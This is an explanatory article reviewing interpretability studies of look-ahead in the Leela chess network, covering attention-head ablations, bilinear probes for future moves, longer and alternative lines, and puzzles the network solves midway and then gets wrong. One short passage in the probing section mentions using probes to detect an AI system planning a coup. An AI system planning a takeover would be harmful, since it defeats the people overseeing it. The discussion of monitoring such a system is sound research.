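Even with both controls, the result has more than one possible explanation. Rook heads carry information along ranks and files, which a network needs for many purposes besides looking ahead. A learned pattern such as "open h-file, king on h8, rook able to reach the file" would probably use them too. The ablation can also cut a direct link to the 1st move's target if that square is one rook move away from the 3rd move's target. In such puzzles, the damage might come from cutting that link and have nothing to do with the consequences of the future move. Jenner and colleagues say that piece movement heads probably have many simpler functions and that other heads are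 probably involved in look-ahead.

### From h4 to g6

Together, the experiments suggest how Leela might solve the knight puzzle. Rook heads help to establish that a rook on h4 would give checkmate, L12H12 passes the result to g6, and the policy head gives the knight move a high score. The evidence for the individual steps is uneven:

| Proposed step in the knight puzzle | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The vector at h4 comes to contain something about the rook's arrival | Patching shows that h4 holds important information, but not what it is |
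| Rook heads carry information from h4 to squares the rook would attack, including the king's | Ablation shows that links of this kind matter in many longer lines; their exact role is an inference |
| The outcome, checkmate, gets back to h4 | Inference |
| L12H12 carries information from h4 to g6 | Ablation shows that this kind of link has a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles |
| The vector at g6 raises the score of the knight move | Follows from the design of the policy head |

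The return to h4 is the least supported step. The piece movement experiment cuts links out of the 3rd move's target square, but not links into it. L12H12 can pass on information about a checkmate only if that information is at h4 before layer 12. The patching results are consistent with h4 holding the conclusion "the rook gives mate here", or only the fact that the h-file is open.

The order of the steps is also partly a guess, because piece movement heads occur throughout the network, including in layers after L12H12, and the ablation was not limited to the earlier heads. The two ablations were separate experiments, so they don't show that both mechanisms work together in the same puzzle. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise description of how Leela implements look-ahead.

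### What "forward and backward in time" means

Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time" and the piece movement heads as moving it "forward in time". Both phrases are figurative, because Leela receives one static position, no moves take place during the forward pass, and the only sequence in the computation is the order of the layers.

"Time" here refers to the order of moves in the principal variation. The transfer from h4 to g6 goes backward because the rook would land on h4 two turns after the knight lands on g6. Information leaving h4 through the rook heads goes forward in the sense that it may help determine what would follow the rook move. The attention weights are not labeled by 1st or 3rd move, and both transfers happen while the rook is still on d4.

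Jenner told Filan that the experiments don't show whether Leela starts with the checkmate and works back to the sacrifice, or starts with possible first moves and evaluates each by its good follow-ups. Either way, information about h4 would have to reach g6 before the network could choose the knight move, so the backward direction is consistent with both procedures.

L12H12 links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's in thousands of puzzles, wherever on the board those squares are. This makes it less plausible that Leela memorised a separate rule for each arrangement of pieces. The head looks more like a reusable component, though it could still serve a fairly general kind of multi-move pattern recognition, which would also need to transfer information between those squares.

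Jenner conceded to Filan that connecting these interventions with look-ahead takes some interpretation, and that ruling out every other explanation is hard. Cutting a link shows that the network depends on it, but not what information it carries. To find out whether the vectors identify the rook move, researchers have to try to read the move from them.

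## Reading future moves out of the network with probes

Jenner and colleagues wanted to find out what Leela stores on the square where the 3rd move will land, so they trained a small model, called a probe, to predict that square from activations taken partway through the forward pass. At its best, the probe picked the right square in 92% of the puzzles held back for testing.

### What a probe can show

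To build a probe, researchers run the trained network on many positions, save its activations and label each position with the fact they are looking for. They then adjust the probe until its predictions match the labels, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe also does well on new positions, the activations must contain the fact in a form that the probe can extract.

The probe has to be simple for its success to be strong evidence that Leela represents future moves. Leela's input contains the whole position, so a strong chess engine used as a probe could find the rook move from the input alone, which would reveal nothing about Leela. A simpler probe can compute less itself, so if it succeeds, the network must have done more of the computation. Yoann Poupart, who develops the lczerolens library, adds in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* that a more complex probe may learn correlations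 in the data instead of the network's own representation. Poupart recommends checking for this with a control task, in which the same probe typically has to learn arbitrary labels, or with a control network that has learned nothing.

Even a very simple probe can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. The rook move might be readable at h4 only as a by-product of computing which squares each piece can reach, and later layers might not use it.

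Jenner told Filan that the probe is obviously about future moves but provides only correlational evidence, while the interventions provide causal evidence but are less obviously about future moves. With only the probing result, Jenner would have called it very suggestive but been "pretty worried" about any claim about the mechanism.

### Why the probe predicts a square and not a board

Jenner and colleagues' first idea for the project was to probe for future board positions. One obstacle was how to write a future board as a label, because a linear probe, the standard choice, can find a fact in one form and miss it in another. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.

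For example, suppose the vector at h4 records whether the square is occupied now and whether that is about to change. The square will be occupied later if exactly one of these is true, and no weighted sum of the two can express "exactly one". A linear probe could therefore predict the change but not the future board, even though the vector contains all the information needed for both.

A position usually has several plausible continuations, so it was also unclear which future board to look for. Leela might represent the most likely future board, the probability of each plausible one, or a board for each move it could make now. Each possibility calls for a different probe, and a failed probe would be hard to interpret.

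Predicting where one move lands avoids most of this. The label is one of 64 squares, and the puzzles have predictable replies, so there is usually only one future move to look for. The earlier experiments also suggested where to look for it.

### The two-step probe

The probe first predicts the target square of the 3rd move, then its source square. The first step uses this formula:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^L)^\top U^\top V\,h_{t_1}^L+c\right)$$

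Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and *y* ranges over the 64 squares. The vector $h_y^L$ holds the 768 numbers at square *y* after layer *L*. *U* and *V* are learned matrices that each turn a vector of 768 numbers into a vector of 32. The constant *c* is also learned. If it is a single number, as it appears to be in the formula, it has no effect, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a softmax unchanged.

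In the knight puzzle, the probe multiplies the vector at g6, where the knight lands, by *V* and the vector at every square by *U*. The score of a square is the dot product of the two results, so it is high when that square's vector matches the one from g6 in the way the probe has learned. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and h4 should have the highest. Researchers call this a bilinear probe because the score is linear in each of the two vectors separately.

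The probe's design copies how L12H12 computes attention, with g6 as the query and h4 as the key. *V* corresponds to the head's query matrix and *U* to its key matrix. Leela's query and key vectors also have length 32, though the probe worked about equally well with other lengths.

L12H12 might itself serve as a probe, with its attention scores as predictions. Jenner and colleagues trained new matrices because nothing had optimised the head for this task. They report that its query and key vectors are enough to read off the 3rd move's target square, without the adjustment that smolgen adds to the score, but they give no accuracy. That figure would be useful because L12H12 is part of Leela, and cutting its link between the two squares is known to damage the choice of move. The trained probe sits outside the network, so nothing in Leela depends on its output.

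The second step finds the source square, $s_3$, in the same way, with its own matrices and constant:

$$\Pr(s_3=y\mid t_3)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^L)^\top U'^\top V'\,h_{t_3}^L+c'\right)$$

Starting from h4, this step should pick d4, where the rook stands. The researchers trained it on the true target squares, but in testing it uses the first step's prediction, so any mistake in that prediction carries over.

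Each layer has its own probe, trained on 70% of the 22,500 puzzles (about 15,750) and tested on the rest. *U* and *V* together contain about 49,000 weights. That is far fewer than Leela has, but still about three per training puzzle, so testing on other puzzles was essential.

### A hint about the 1st move

The researchers give the probe the 1st move's target square. They note that this square can be taken from Leela's policy, whose top choice is always the correct move in these puzzles. But the network outputs its policy only at the end of the forward pass, so a probe on an early layer receives information that the network may not yet have computed.

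The probe is given the square where the 1st move lands, which is a substantial hint. A chess player who hears that the solution begins with a knight landing on g6 will find the rook move much sooner. Predicting where the 3rd move lands from this hint is easier than finding the line from scratch. The probe's success also doesn't show that information about the rook move was available before Leela selected the knight move. Look-ahead requires this, since a future move can help to choose the present one only if the network represents it in time. The L12H12 ablation is better evidence on that point.

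The score also depends on two vectors, so a correct prediction doesn't show which one holds the information. The vector at h4 might record that a piece will land there, or the vector at g6 might record that the follow-up comes on h4. The second is quite plausible after layer 12, because by then L12H12 has often carried information from h4 to g6.

### Accuracy through the layers

Probe accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12. The paper plots accuracy for the other layers but doesn't give the values. Accuracy doesn't improve in the last two layers, perhaps because the policy head needs only the current move.

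The 92% accuracy is for the target square only. Jenner and colleagues sometimes describe it as the accuracy for predicting the move, but a move also has a source square, and they report no separate accuracy for predicting that. The probe can't get the whole move right more often than it gets the target square right, so 92% is an upper limit on its accuracy for the whole move.

Jenner told Filan that the rise through the layers was "kind of encouraging". The rise suggests that the network's computation makes the 3rd move easier to read. If the move were equally easy to extract from the input, probes on the first layers would do as well as probes on later ones. However, the peak comes slightly too late to describe what L12H12 receives, which is the vectors after layer 11.

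### What the random network rules out

Guessing at random among the 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time. As a more demanding baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, which has learned nothing about chess. That probe was right 15% of the time, plus or minus two percentage points.

The 15% accuracy on a random network is nearly ten times the rate of random guessing. The probe can beat guessing because a random network still passes on a scrambled version of the position, and the probe is also given the square where the 1st move lands. It could learn, for instance, that the 3rd move often lands near the 1st or on certain kinds of occupied squares. The 15% is probably a rough measure of how well the probe can predict from such regularities.

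The gap between 15% and 92% shows that the probe doesn't work out the 3rd move by itself, but it doesn't show that Leela represents that move as a future move. Any well-trained chess network probably represents which pieces attack which squares, where checks are possible and how exposed each king is, while a random network doesn't. Given g6 as a hint, a probe might predict h4 by combining a few of these facts, such as "a rook can reach this square" and "a rook here would attack the king if the pawn left the file". Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore can't separate information about this particular follow-up from general information about the position.

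The choice of puzzles helps a little, because their 3rd move is not obvious to every trained chess network. Little Demon 2, the small network used to filter the puzzles, assigned that move at most 10% probability even when given the position where the move should be played. But Leela is far larger than Little Demon 2, and its general features are presumably much richer.

The appendices contain no stronger control. They only repeat the comparison with the random network, separately for puzzles in which the first two moves share a target square and puzzles in which they don't. Several better tests seem feasible:

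- Train the same probe on a weaker chess network, such as Little Demon 2 or an early checkpoint of Leela. If it also reached about 90%, general chess features would probably be enough.
- Run the finished probe on the corrupted positions from the patching experiment, still giving it g6 as the 1st move's target. With h6 blocked, the rook no longer gives mate on h4. If the probe still chose h4, it would be reading the geometry of the pieces more than a worked-out line.
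- Train the probe to predict a legal but pointless 3rd move. This would show how much of the accuracy depends on the move being the right one.

Without a test of this kind, the 92% accuracy is good evidence that a probe can easily work out the follow-up move from Leela's activations, but weaker evidence that Leela itself has computed that move.

The probe's single pair of matrices also works for thousands of puzzles with different pieces on different squares. If Leela stored each tactic in its own format, one small probe would be unlikely to decode them all. In the comments on their post, Jenner and colleagues cite the attention heads, and "more arguably" the probe, as signs that Leela uses the same mechanisms in many kinds of position.

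### Why the puzzles make 92% possible

The 92% accuracy applies to positions that the researchers selected to make the 3rd move predictable. Their filters remove most positions where the opponent has two equally good replies that call for different follow-ups, because even a perfect probe could be right only about half the time there. The filters also keep only puzzles that Leela solves, so the label is both the best move and the move Leela would play. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the probe is in ordinary positions, where several continuations are reasonable and Leela may be wrong about the best one.

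The need for such labels limits the use of probes on other AI systems. A commenter on the post suggested that similar methods might predict which future actions a system's current actions were leading up to, and so reveal whether it was planning a coup. Jenner replied that the team had trained its probes on positions where they had reason to believe they knew which line Leela was considering. In a realistic case, there might be no examples where anyone knew for sure why the system acted as it did.

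### From reading to steering

The best way to show that Leela uses the information the probe reads would be to change that information and see whether Leela's move changes. Filan asked Jenner about the simplest version, removing the future move that the probe has found.

The formula suggests how this could work. For a given 1st move, the vector $w=U^\top V\,h_{t_1}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores h4 by how far its vector points in that direction. Replacing $h$, the vector at h4, with

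$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

removes the component along *w*. The probe's score for h4 then no longer depends on what was there.

Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often hurts Leela's play, but that random changes to the activations have similarly large effects. The damage therefore can't be attributed to losing the future move. The result also doesn't show that Leela ignores the information, because the direction a probe finds to predict the 3rd move may not be the one later layers use, and the network may hold the same information in other directions.

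A more convincing experiment would add something to the activations instead of removing it. In a position with two winning plans, researchers could alter the activations to point to the follow-up of the second plan, then check whether Leela switched to the first move of that plan. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that particular switch. Jenner said it would be nice to make the network choose another move by adding vectors obtained from the probe, but that the team had no such results.

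Patching and ablation are still the evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, and the probe is the evidence that this information identifies the 3rd move. These results fit together well, especially since the probe copies the form of a head that Leela relies on, but the team ran no experiment that connects them.

### The lczerolens reproduction

In December 2024, Poupart set out to reproduce the study with lczerolens, partly so that others could extend the experiments to different networks. Poupart's post explains the methods, but its sections for results on attention patterns, probing and activation patching all read "Empty for now". lczerolens' *Tutorials* (2024) lists a notebook with the study's title but gives no results either. The project therefore provides no evidence for or against the 92%. Repeating the work should be fairly easy, since Jenner and colleagues published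 their code and needed only about a day on one fast graphics processor for all their experiments.

In later studies of the same network, Sandmann and colleagues applied probes to puzzles that Leela gets wrong, and Cruz probed for other moves in the line, as far as the 7th.

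## Longer lines and alternative lines

The experiments described so far test for one future move, the player's next one, in puzzles with a single good line. In a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Cruz used the same network and much the same methods to test whether Leela's choice also depends on the 5th and 7th moves, and whether the network represents more than one line at a time. The evidence is good for the 5th move and much weaker for the 7th. The results on alternative lines come closer than any other patching experiment to showing that the network compares lines, but they also have a simpler explanation.

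### Sorting puzzles by target square

Jenner and colleagues found stronger effects in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Longer lines allow many more combinations of this kind, so Cruz labeled every puzzle with one digit per move, representing the move's target square. The first move's target square is 1, and each new target square gets the next unused digit. A move to an earlier target square repeats that square's digit.

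In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. Some invented examples show how other labels arise:

- 123: a rook gives check on e8, the king steps aside to h7, and the queen lands on h5.
- 122: a rook gives check on e8, a bishop blocks on f8, and the rook captures the bishop there.
- 111: a knight captures on e5, a pawn recaptures on e5, and a bishop captures on e5.
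- 11223: the player gives up a knight on g6 and then a rook on h8, the opponent captures each of them where it landed, and the queen lands on h5.

Nearly all three-move puzzles have the label 111, 112, 122 or 123. The label 121 is rare because the player would have to move to the same square twice, and their own piece would normally still be on it.

An M in front of the label marks a line with checkmate, and an N marks a line without it, so the knight puzzle is M112. Letter sequences describe patterns within a line. For example, AAC means three consecutive moves in which the first two share a target square and the third has a different one. An 11223 puzzle contains this pattern twice, in moves 1 to 3 and in moves 3 to 5.

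The study uses three sets of Lichess puzzles:

| Puzzles | Used for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| About 22,000 | 3rd and 5th moves | The selection made by Jenner and colleagues |
| About 2,200 | 7th move | The line has exactly seven moves; the weak network gives the 1st move at most 20%; Leela gives each of the first three moves at least 50% |
| 609 | Alternative lines | Leela is undecided between two first moves |

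In principle, seven moves can share target squares in 877 ways, although the rules of chess exclude many of these types. For the 5th and 7th moves, Cruz analysed only types with at least 50 puzzles. This guards against picking favourable examples, but it leaves many seven-move types untested.

### The 5th move

In most types of five-move puzzle, swapping activations at the 5th move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct 1st move. The player reaches that square only after the opponent has replied twice. This is the most solid addition to the earlier findings, because it shows that squares beyond the player's 3rd move also influence the choice of the 1st.

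The size of the effect depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz found that the pattern formed by the future move and the two moves before it predicts the size fairly well:

| Pattern | What happens | As moves 1 to 3 | As moves 3 to 5 | Effect of a swap at the last square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player lands elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
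| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the 3rd and 5th moves, and it also holds in the other groups of five-move puzzles that allow the comparison. Among lines that begin with 111, the effect at the 5th move's square grows from 11122 to 11123 to 11112, and among lines that begin with 123, from 12344 to 12345 to 12334. For the 7th move, ACC is again the weakest, but ABC and AAC have about the same effect. The comparison for this move works only between lines whose first four moves have the same labels.

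Cruz concludes that Leela probably processes the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves by similar means, and that the pattern of moves matters more than its place in the line. A network that can handle "give up a piece, then land elsewhere" once could apply the same components again two moves later, instead of needing separate ones for each distance. Cruz says the study can't settle whether such reuse is a sign of look-ahead or of multi-move patterns.

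The rule needs some caution because it came from the same plots that support it, and those plots show curves for each type without a statistical test of the order. It also has exceptions. Under the rule, the 3rd move should have a weak effect in 12223 puzzles, a moderate effect in 12334 puzzles and a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, but the three effects are about equal.

The pattern of squares may also be a proxy for other differences between the lines. AAC lines are mostly sacrifices, which depend heavily on the follow-up. In ACC lines, the player captures a piece that has just moved to the capture square. An edit elsewhere on the board could ruin such a line while leaving the capture possible. The vector at the capture square would then hardly change, and swapping it would have little effect. So a weak effect for ACC doesn't necessarily mean that Leela doesn't use information about those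 moves.

### The 7th move

For the 7th move, the patching effects are small but not zero in most types of puzzle. Cruz also trained probes to predict the target squares of the moves in 1123456 puzzles. Their accuracy falls for more distant moves. For the 7th move it is low, and only slightly better than that of a probe trained on a random network. He infers that the 7th move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

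The dataset is too small to locate such a limit. Jenner and colleagues trained their probe on nearly 16,000 puzzles, while the whole seven-move dataset has about 2,200, spread over many types. A probe trained on so few examples might do badly even if the network contained the information.

The labels are also less reliable. The conditions for this dataset require Leela to favour the first three moves, but it doesn't have to favour the fifth or seventh. They also no longer require the opponent's first reply to be obvious to the weak network. Leela may therefore represent a different line from the one Lichess lists.

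These problems could hide a representation of the 7th move, but they aren't evidence of one, and a small advantage over a random network is weak evidence. The claim that Leela processes information "up to seven moves ahead" therefore depends mainly on the small patching effects. It is safer to say that the evidence extends to the 5th move.

### The opponent's moves

In puzzles labelled 12345, every move has a different target square, so researchers can test the opponent's moves separately from the player's. Probes predict both sides' moves with high accuracy, generally best after layer 13. Surprisingly, the 4th move of the line (the opponent's) is harder to predict than the 5th (the player's).

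A program that worked through the line one move at a time would need to find the 4th move before the 5th. Leela may instead track the player's own plan better than the opponent's replies. Or several 4th moves by the opponent may allow the same 5th move, which would make the 5th easier for any method to predict.

Probes on the random network also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones. This may be because the pieces involved in the first two moves are already in place, so even a scrambled copy of the present position helps to predict those moves. If so, part of the drop in accuracy on later moves doesn't reflect how far Leela looks ahead. Cruz suggests that common opening patterns might explain the difference, but the puzzles start partway through a game.

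In patching, however, a 2nd or 4th move with its own target square has no significant direct effect on Leela's choice in any type of puzzle. Cruz thinks the network may use information about these moves indirectly. As in the shorter lines, the edits used for patching are a poor test of the opponent's moves, so it is still unclear whether Leela uses the information that the probes can decode.

### Which heads matter in which puzzles

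L12H12, the best-understood part of Leela's look-ahead mechanism, matters mainly in 112 puzzles. In these puzzles, replacing its output with the output from the corrupted position lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 33%. This is the largest effect of any head in any type of three-move puzzle. L12H12 matters less in the other types, and 122 and 123 puzzles don't depend strongly on any single head.

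Cruz also split the 112 puzzles by whether the line ended in checkmate. Cutting the head's link from the 3rd move to the 1st did considerably more damage in the mating lines.

In longer lines, L12H12 also carries information from more distant moves. In 11223 and 11112 puzzles, it links the 5th move's target square directly to the 1st move's, and it does so more weakly in 11234 puzzles. In a few seven-move types, the link from the 7th move to the 1st has a small effect. When the AAC pattern occurs twice in a line, the later occurrence tends to dominate. In 11223 puzzles, for example, the link from the 3rd move is weaker than in any other type that begins with 112.

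These direct links suggest that information about a distant move doesn't have to pass back through each earlier move in turn. But in 11223 and 12223 puzzles, L12H12 also links the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's. L13H3, a head in the next layer, links the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's in some five-move puzzles, so Leela could be relaying information from the 5th move to the 1st through the 3rd. Nobody has tested whether the two heads work together.

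Cruz looked more closely at L13H3 and three other heads that had large effects in the patching experiments:

| Head | Puzzles in which it matters | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| L12H17 | Five-move lines that begin with 11 and end on two different squares, especially lines that return to the first square, such as 11231 | Links the 3rd move to the 1st |
| L13H3 | Five-move lines that begin with 11 and in which the 4th move shares a square with the 3rd or the 5th, such as 11223 and 11233 | The same link, but with a smaller effect |
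| L11H10 and L11H13 | Lines with repeated captures on one square, such as 111, 11111 and 11112 | Unclear |

L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles. It is more important in lines without checkmate, whereas L12H12 is more important in lines with checkmate, so the two heads may complement each other. In lines like 11231, L12H17 is more important than L12H12.

However, the description of L12H17 doesn't fit all the results. An appendix also lists 11222 and 12223 among the types that respond strongly to this head. The last two moves of an 11222 line share a square, and a 12223 line doesn't begin with 11.

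Replacing the whole output of L11H10 or L11H13 affects Leela's choice, but cutting either head's links between the target squares has very little effect. The test may have cut the wrong links. When every capture happens on the same square, no information has to move from one target square to another. Leela would instead need the number of attackers and defenders of that square, which these heads might bring in from the squares where those pieces stand. An experiment that cut the links from those squares could check this guess.

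L12H12 also departs from its proposed role in some puzzles. Under the general rule, it should draw mainly on the 5th move in 12334 puzzles, but it draws on the 3rd. In two of the seven-move types, the head seems to move information between squares with no known part in the line. The heads probably respond to features of the position that the labels capture only roughly.

### Two lines that Leela rates about equally

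Search requires a comparison between lines, and Jenner and colleagues listed the lack of any test for this among the main limitations of their work. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela hesitates between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. The conditions were strict:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either one, it gives at least 70% to a particular reply, and then at least 70% to a particular 3rd move.
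- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines land on four different squares.
- One line is the puzzle's solution. It has three moves and doesn't end in checkmate.
- The edit that creates the corrupted position makes both first moves much less attractive to Leela.

Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met these conditions. Leela assigns roughly equal probabilities to the first moves of the two lines, but the lines are not equally good, since Lichess selects positions in which only one move keeps the advantage. The two probabilities still differ appreciably in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

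Suppose Leela assigns substantial probability to both a knight move and a queen move. Swapping activations at the queen move's target square consistently makes the knight move more probable. This is expected, because the policy head uses that square directly and the probabilities must add up to 1. More surprisingly, swapping activations at the target square of the 3rd move in the queen line often makes the knight move more probable too. Likewise, swapping them at the target square of the 3rd move in the knight line often makes the queen move more probable.

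The earlier patching experiments showed only that a first move depends on its own follow-up. Here, information about one line's follow-up affects the probability of an alternative first move. A player who compares lines would similarly switch to the knight move when the queen move's follow-up no longer works.

But the result doesn't require any comparison inside the 15 layers. The policy head turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities with a softmax, so the log-odds of the knight move are

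$$\ln\frac{p_K}{1-p_K}=s_K-\ln\Big(e^{s_Q}+\sum_{\text{other moves}}e^{s}\Big)$$

where $s_K$ and $s_Q$ are the scores of the knight and queen moves. Anything that lowers the queen move's score automatically raises the odds of the knight move. For example, suppose both moves start at 45% and a swap lowers the queen move's score by 1. The knight move then rises to 63%, although its own score hasn't changed.

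Leela could therefore process the two lines separately, with each follow-up supporting only its own first move. If each score reflected how well its line turns out, the softmax would amount to a simple comparison of outcomes. But recognising two multi-move patterns side by side would produce the same result. It would help to measure the scores before the softmax. If a swap in the queen line also raised the knight move's score relative to the other legal moves, the lines would have to interact inside the network.

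The behaviour of L12H12 suggests that the network mostly processes alternative lines separately. When Cruz cut the head's links in these puzzles, he found that it carries information from the 3rd move of each line to the 1st move of the same line, but little between lines. This agrees with *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which found that the top two moves of the newer BT4 network depend on largely separate internal features.

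The effects are also smaller than in puzzles with one good line. Cruz attributes this largely to Leela splitting its probability between two moves. That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering a move's score by a given amount lowers its log-odds by the same amount, whatever their starting value. Leela may depend less on either follow-up when it rates two moves about equally. Because the two moves start with similar probabilities, even a small effect can change Leela's top choice, so a switch from one line to the other is less impressive than it sounds.

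The samples are also small. The appendix reports results for four types, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and two of these are below the minimum of 50 used elsewhere in the study. The main example, with 71 puzzles, is labelled 123425. The first three digits describe the line Leela prefers and the last three describe the alternative. The middle digit of each half is 2 because the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines.

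### Two routes to checkmate

Cruz also wanted to examine L12H12 in puzzles of type 112 where either of two first moves forces checkmate. He found none on Lichess and suggested that such positions might be too rare to have appeared in Leela's training. A more likely reason for their absence from Lichess is that the site looks for puzzles with only one winning move.

He composed some positions instead. In one of them, Leela chose neither mate, and L12H12 only weakly linked the follow-ups to their first moves. When he changed the position to make some competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mating moves and the links became much stronger. L12H12 then also linked the 3rd move of each line to the 1st move of the other.

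Cruz interprets these cross-links as a sign that Leela evaluates several winning lines together. They are the study's only direct evidence that lines interact, but they come from a few composed positions. The head may also be less selective than this interpretation assumes, passing information from any promising mating square to any promising first move.

Jenner described a related experiment to Filan. The team set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves would start a mating sequence, and measured Leela's evaluation of the position instead of its choice of move. The evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of the two moves but fell when they intervened on both, as if Leela no longer detected a win. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" and to taking the maximum of the two lines.

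This test is in some ways better than the one with two first moves, because the evaluation isn't a distribution over moves, so the softmax over moves can't produce the result. A search also takes the maximum when it evaluates a position by its best line. The team never published the experiment, and Jenner called it something they had briefly tried.

The network could also produce this result by simply adding up two signs of a winning position. Suppose the log-odds of winning are −1 without either mate, and each available mate adds 5. Leela would then put the chance of winning at almost 100% with both mates available, 98% with one blocked, and 27% with both blocked. The evaluation would fall sharply only when both mates were blocked.

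Measuring the evaluation in log-odds would help distinguish a maximum from a sum, but doing this properly would take many positions. Jenner said that finding such positions automatically is probably possible but not trivial. Filan suggested using the tags that Lichess attaches to its puzzles, but Jenner thought these mostly describe geometric motifs as human players see them.

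## Puzzles the network solves midway and then gets wrong

The experiments described so far mostly used puzzles that Leela solves, so they couldn't show whether look-ahead also happens when it picks a wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move is Leela's top choice partway through the forward pass but not at the end. Many of them show the usual signs of look-ahead, which suggests that Leela can represent a winning line and still play something else. They first posted the study in August 2025 and revised it in 2026, adding puzzles and several new controls.

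One of their examples is a mate in two for Black. The queen captures on f1 with check, White takes the queen, and a rook mates on d1. After layer 12, the queen capture has a probability of 88%. It falls to 31% after layer 13 and to 6% in the final output, where the top choice is a quiet queen retreat to c8 with 37%. After layer 12, that retreat had a probability of 0.07%. (Layer 13 is the last but one.)

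### Reading the policy before the last layer

Normally, only the vectors from the last layer reach the policy head. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, gives the output head the vectors from an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. For Leela, the researchers pass all 64 vectors from each layer to the policy head and get that layer's move probabilities.

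This is easy in networks whose layers only add to the residual stream, because skipping the later layers is the same as setting their additions to zero. Leela also rescales the total after every addition. If $h$ is the vector at a square before a layer, the layer computes

$$h'=N\big(\alpha h+A(h)\big),\qquad h''=N\big(\alpha h'+F(h')\big)$$

where *A* is the attention step, *F* is the feed-forward step and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. *N* is layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias.

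In a full forward pass, a vector goes through 30 of these normalisations, but only 22 by the end of layer 10. Passing it straight from there to the policy head would skip eight learned rescalings.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the later layers run but set the outputs of their attention and feed-forward steps to zero. The vectors still pass through the remaining normalisations, which keep their learned scales and compute new means and standard deviations. The researchers drop the later layers' biases, because these would also add to the vectors. Keeping the normalisation biases changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

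Some versions of the lens train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output. These versions would be unsuitable for finding forgotten puzzles, because the training would penalise the disagreements with the final output that define them.

A reading from layer 10 is still somewhat artificial. The policy head never received vectors from that layer in training, so its output need not reflect any preference the network has at that point. The best reason to take the readings seriously is that they produce recognisable chess moves, which get better with each phase of the network.

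### Strength by layer

The researchers treated the reading from each layer as a separate player. In a tournament, every pair of players met in 200 openings, once with each colour. Each player always chose its most probable move. The players also competed against other bots on Lichess.

| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
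| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Full network | 2268 | 2099 |

Sandmann and colleagues divide this progress into three phases: a quick rise up to layer 5, a plateau up to about layer 10, and a steep climb from layer 11. The last layer alone adds almost 600 points in the tournament. The climb begins close to L12H12, the head that often links the 3rd move to the 1st. This fits the idea that look-ahead contributes to Leela's strength, but those layers presumably do many other things too.

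The leading move can change several times between layers before the network reaches its final choice. In one solved puzzle, much like the knight puzzle, Black gives up a knight on g3 and then mates with a rook on h6. Queen moves lead at the input, and captures lead in the first few layers. The knight move takes the lead at layer 6, loses it to a bad queen check at layers 9 and 10, and then regains it. A rook move overtakes it at layer 12, but the knight move finishes first at 88%.

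Leela typically seems to keep reordering the moves from layer to layer rather than gradually becoming surer of one. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking of moves has little correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12, and the policies are about equally spread out at every layer. This reordering means the correct move will sometimes rank first at some layer by luck.

### The forgotten puzzles

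To collect forgotten puzzles, the researchers used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. The main difference is that the correct first move must be the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Leela must still give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves. This produced 8,648 puzzles. Leela solves another 23,601 puzzles that pass the filters.

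In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, where the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. The correct first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of them, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues take this as a first sign that Leela avoids risk.

I don't think we can conclude much from these figures alone. The filters favour sacrifices regardless of how Leela handles them, as the earlier set of solved puzzles showed. An earlier version of the paper gives a much lower share of sacrifices for solved puzzles (26.4%), but those puzzles come from a general set without the same filters. Also, most legal moves in an ordinary position are quiet, so a wrong move will often be quiet whatever caused the mistake.

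"Solved midway" also overstates what the network does in some of these puzzles. In three of the six that the paper presents in detail, including the one with the queen capture on f1, the correct move already ranks first after layer 0. A single layer is unlikely to have worked out a mate. The correct moves in all three are captures with check, and the early layers favour captures in general.

In 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles (43.7%), the correct move still ranks first after layer 13, so the last layer must demote it. In 62.8% of the 7,901 puzzles in an earlier version of the paper, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the feed-forward step could have demoted it.

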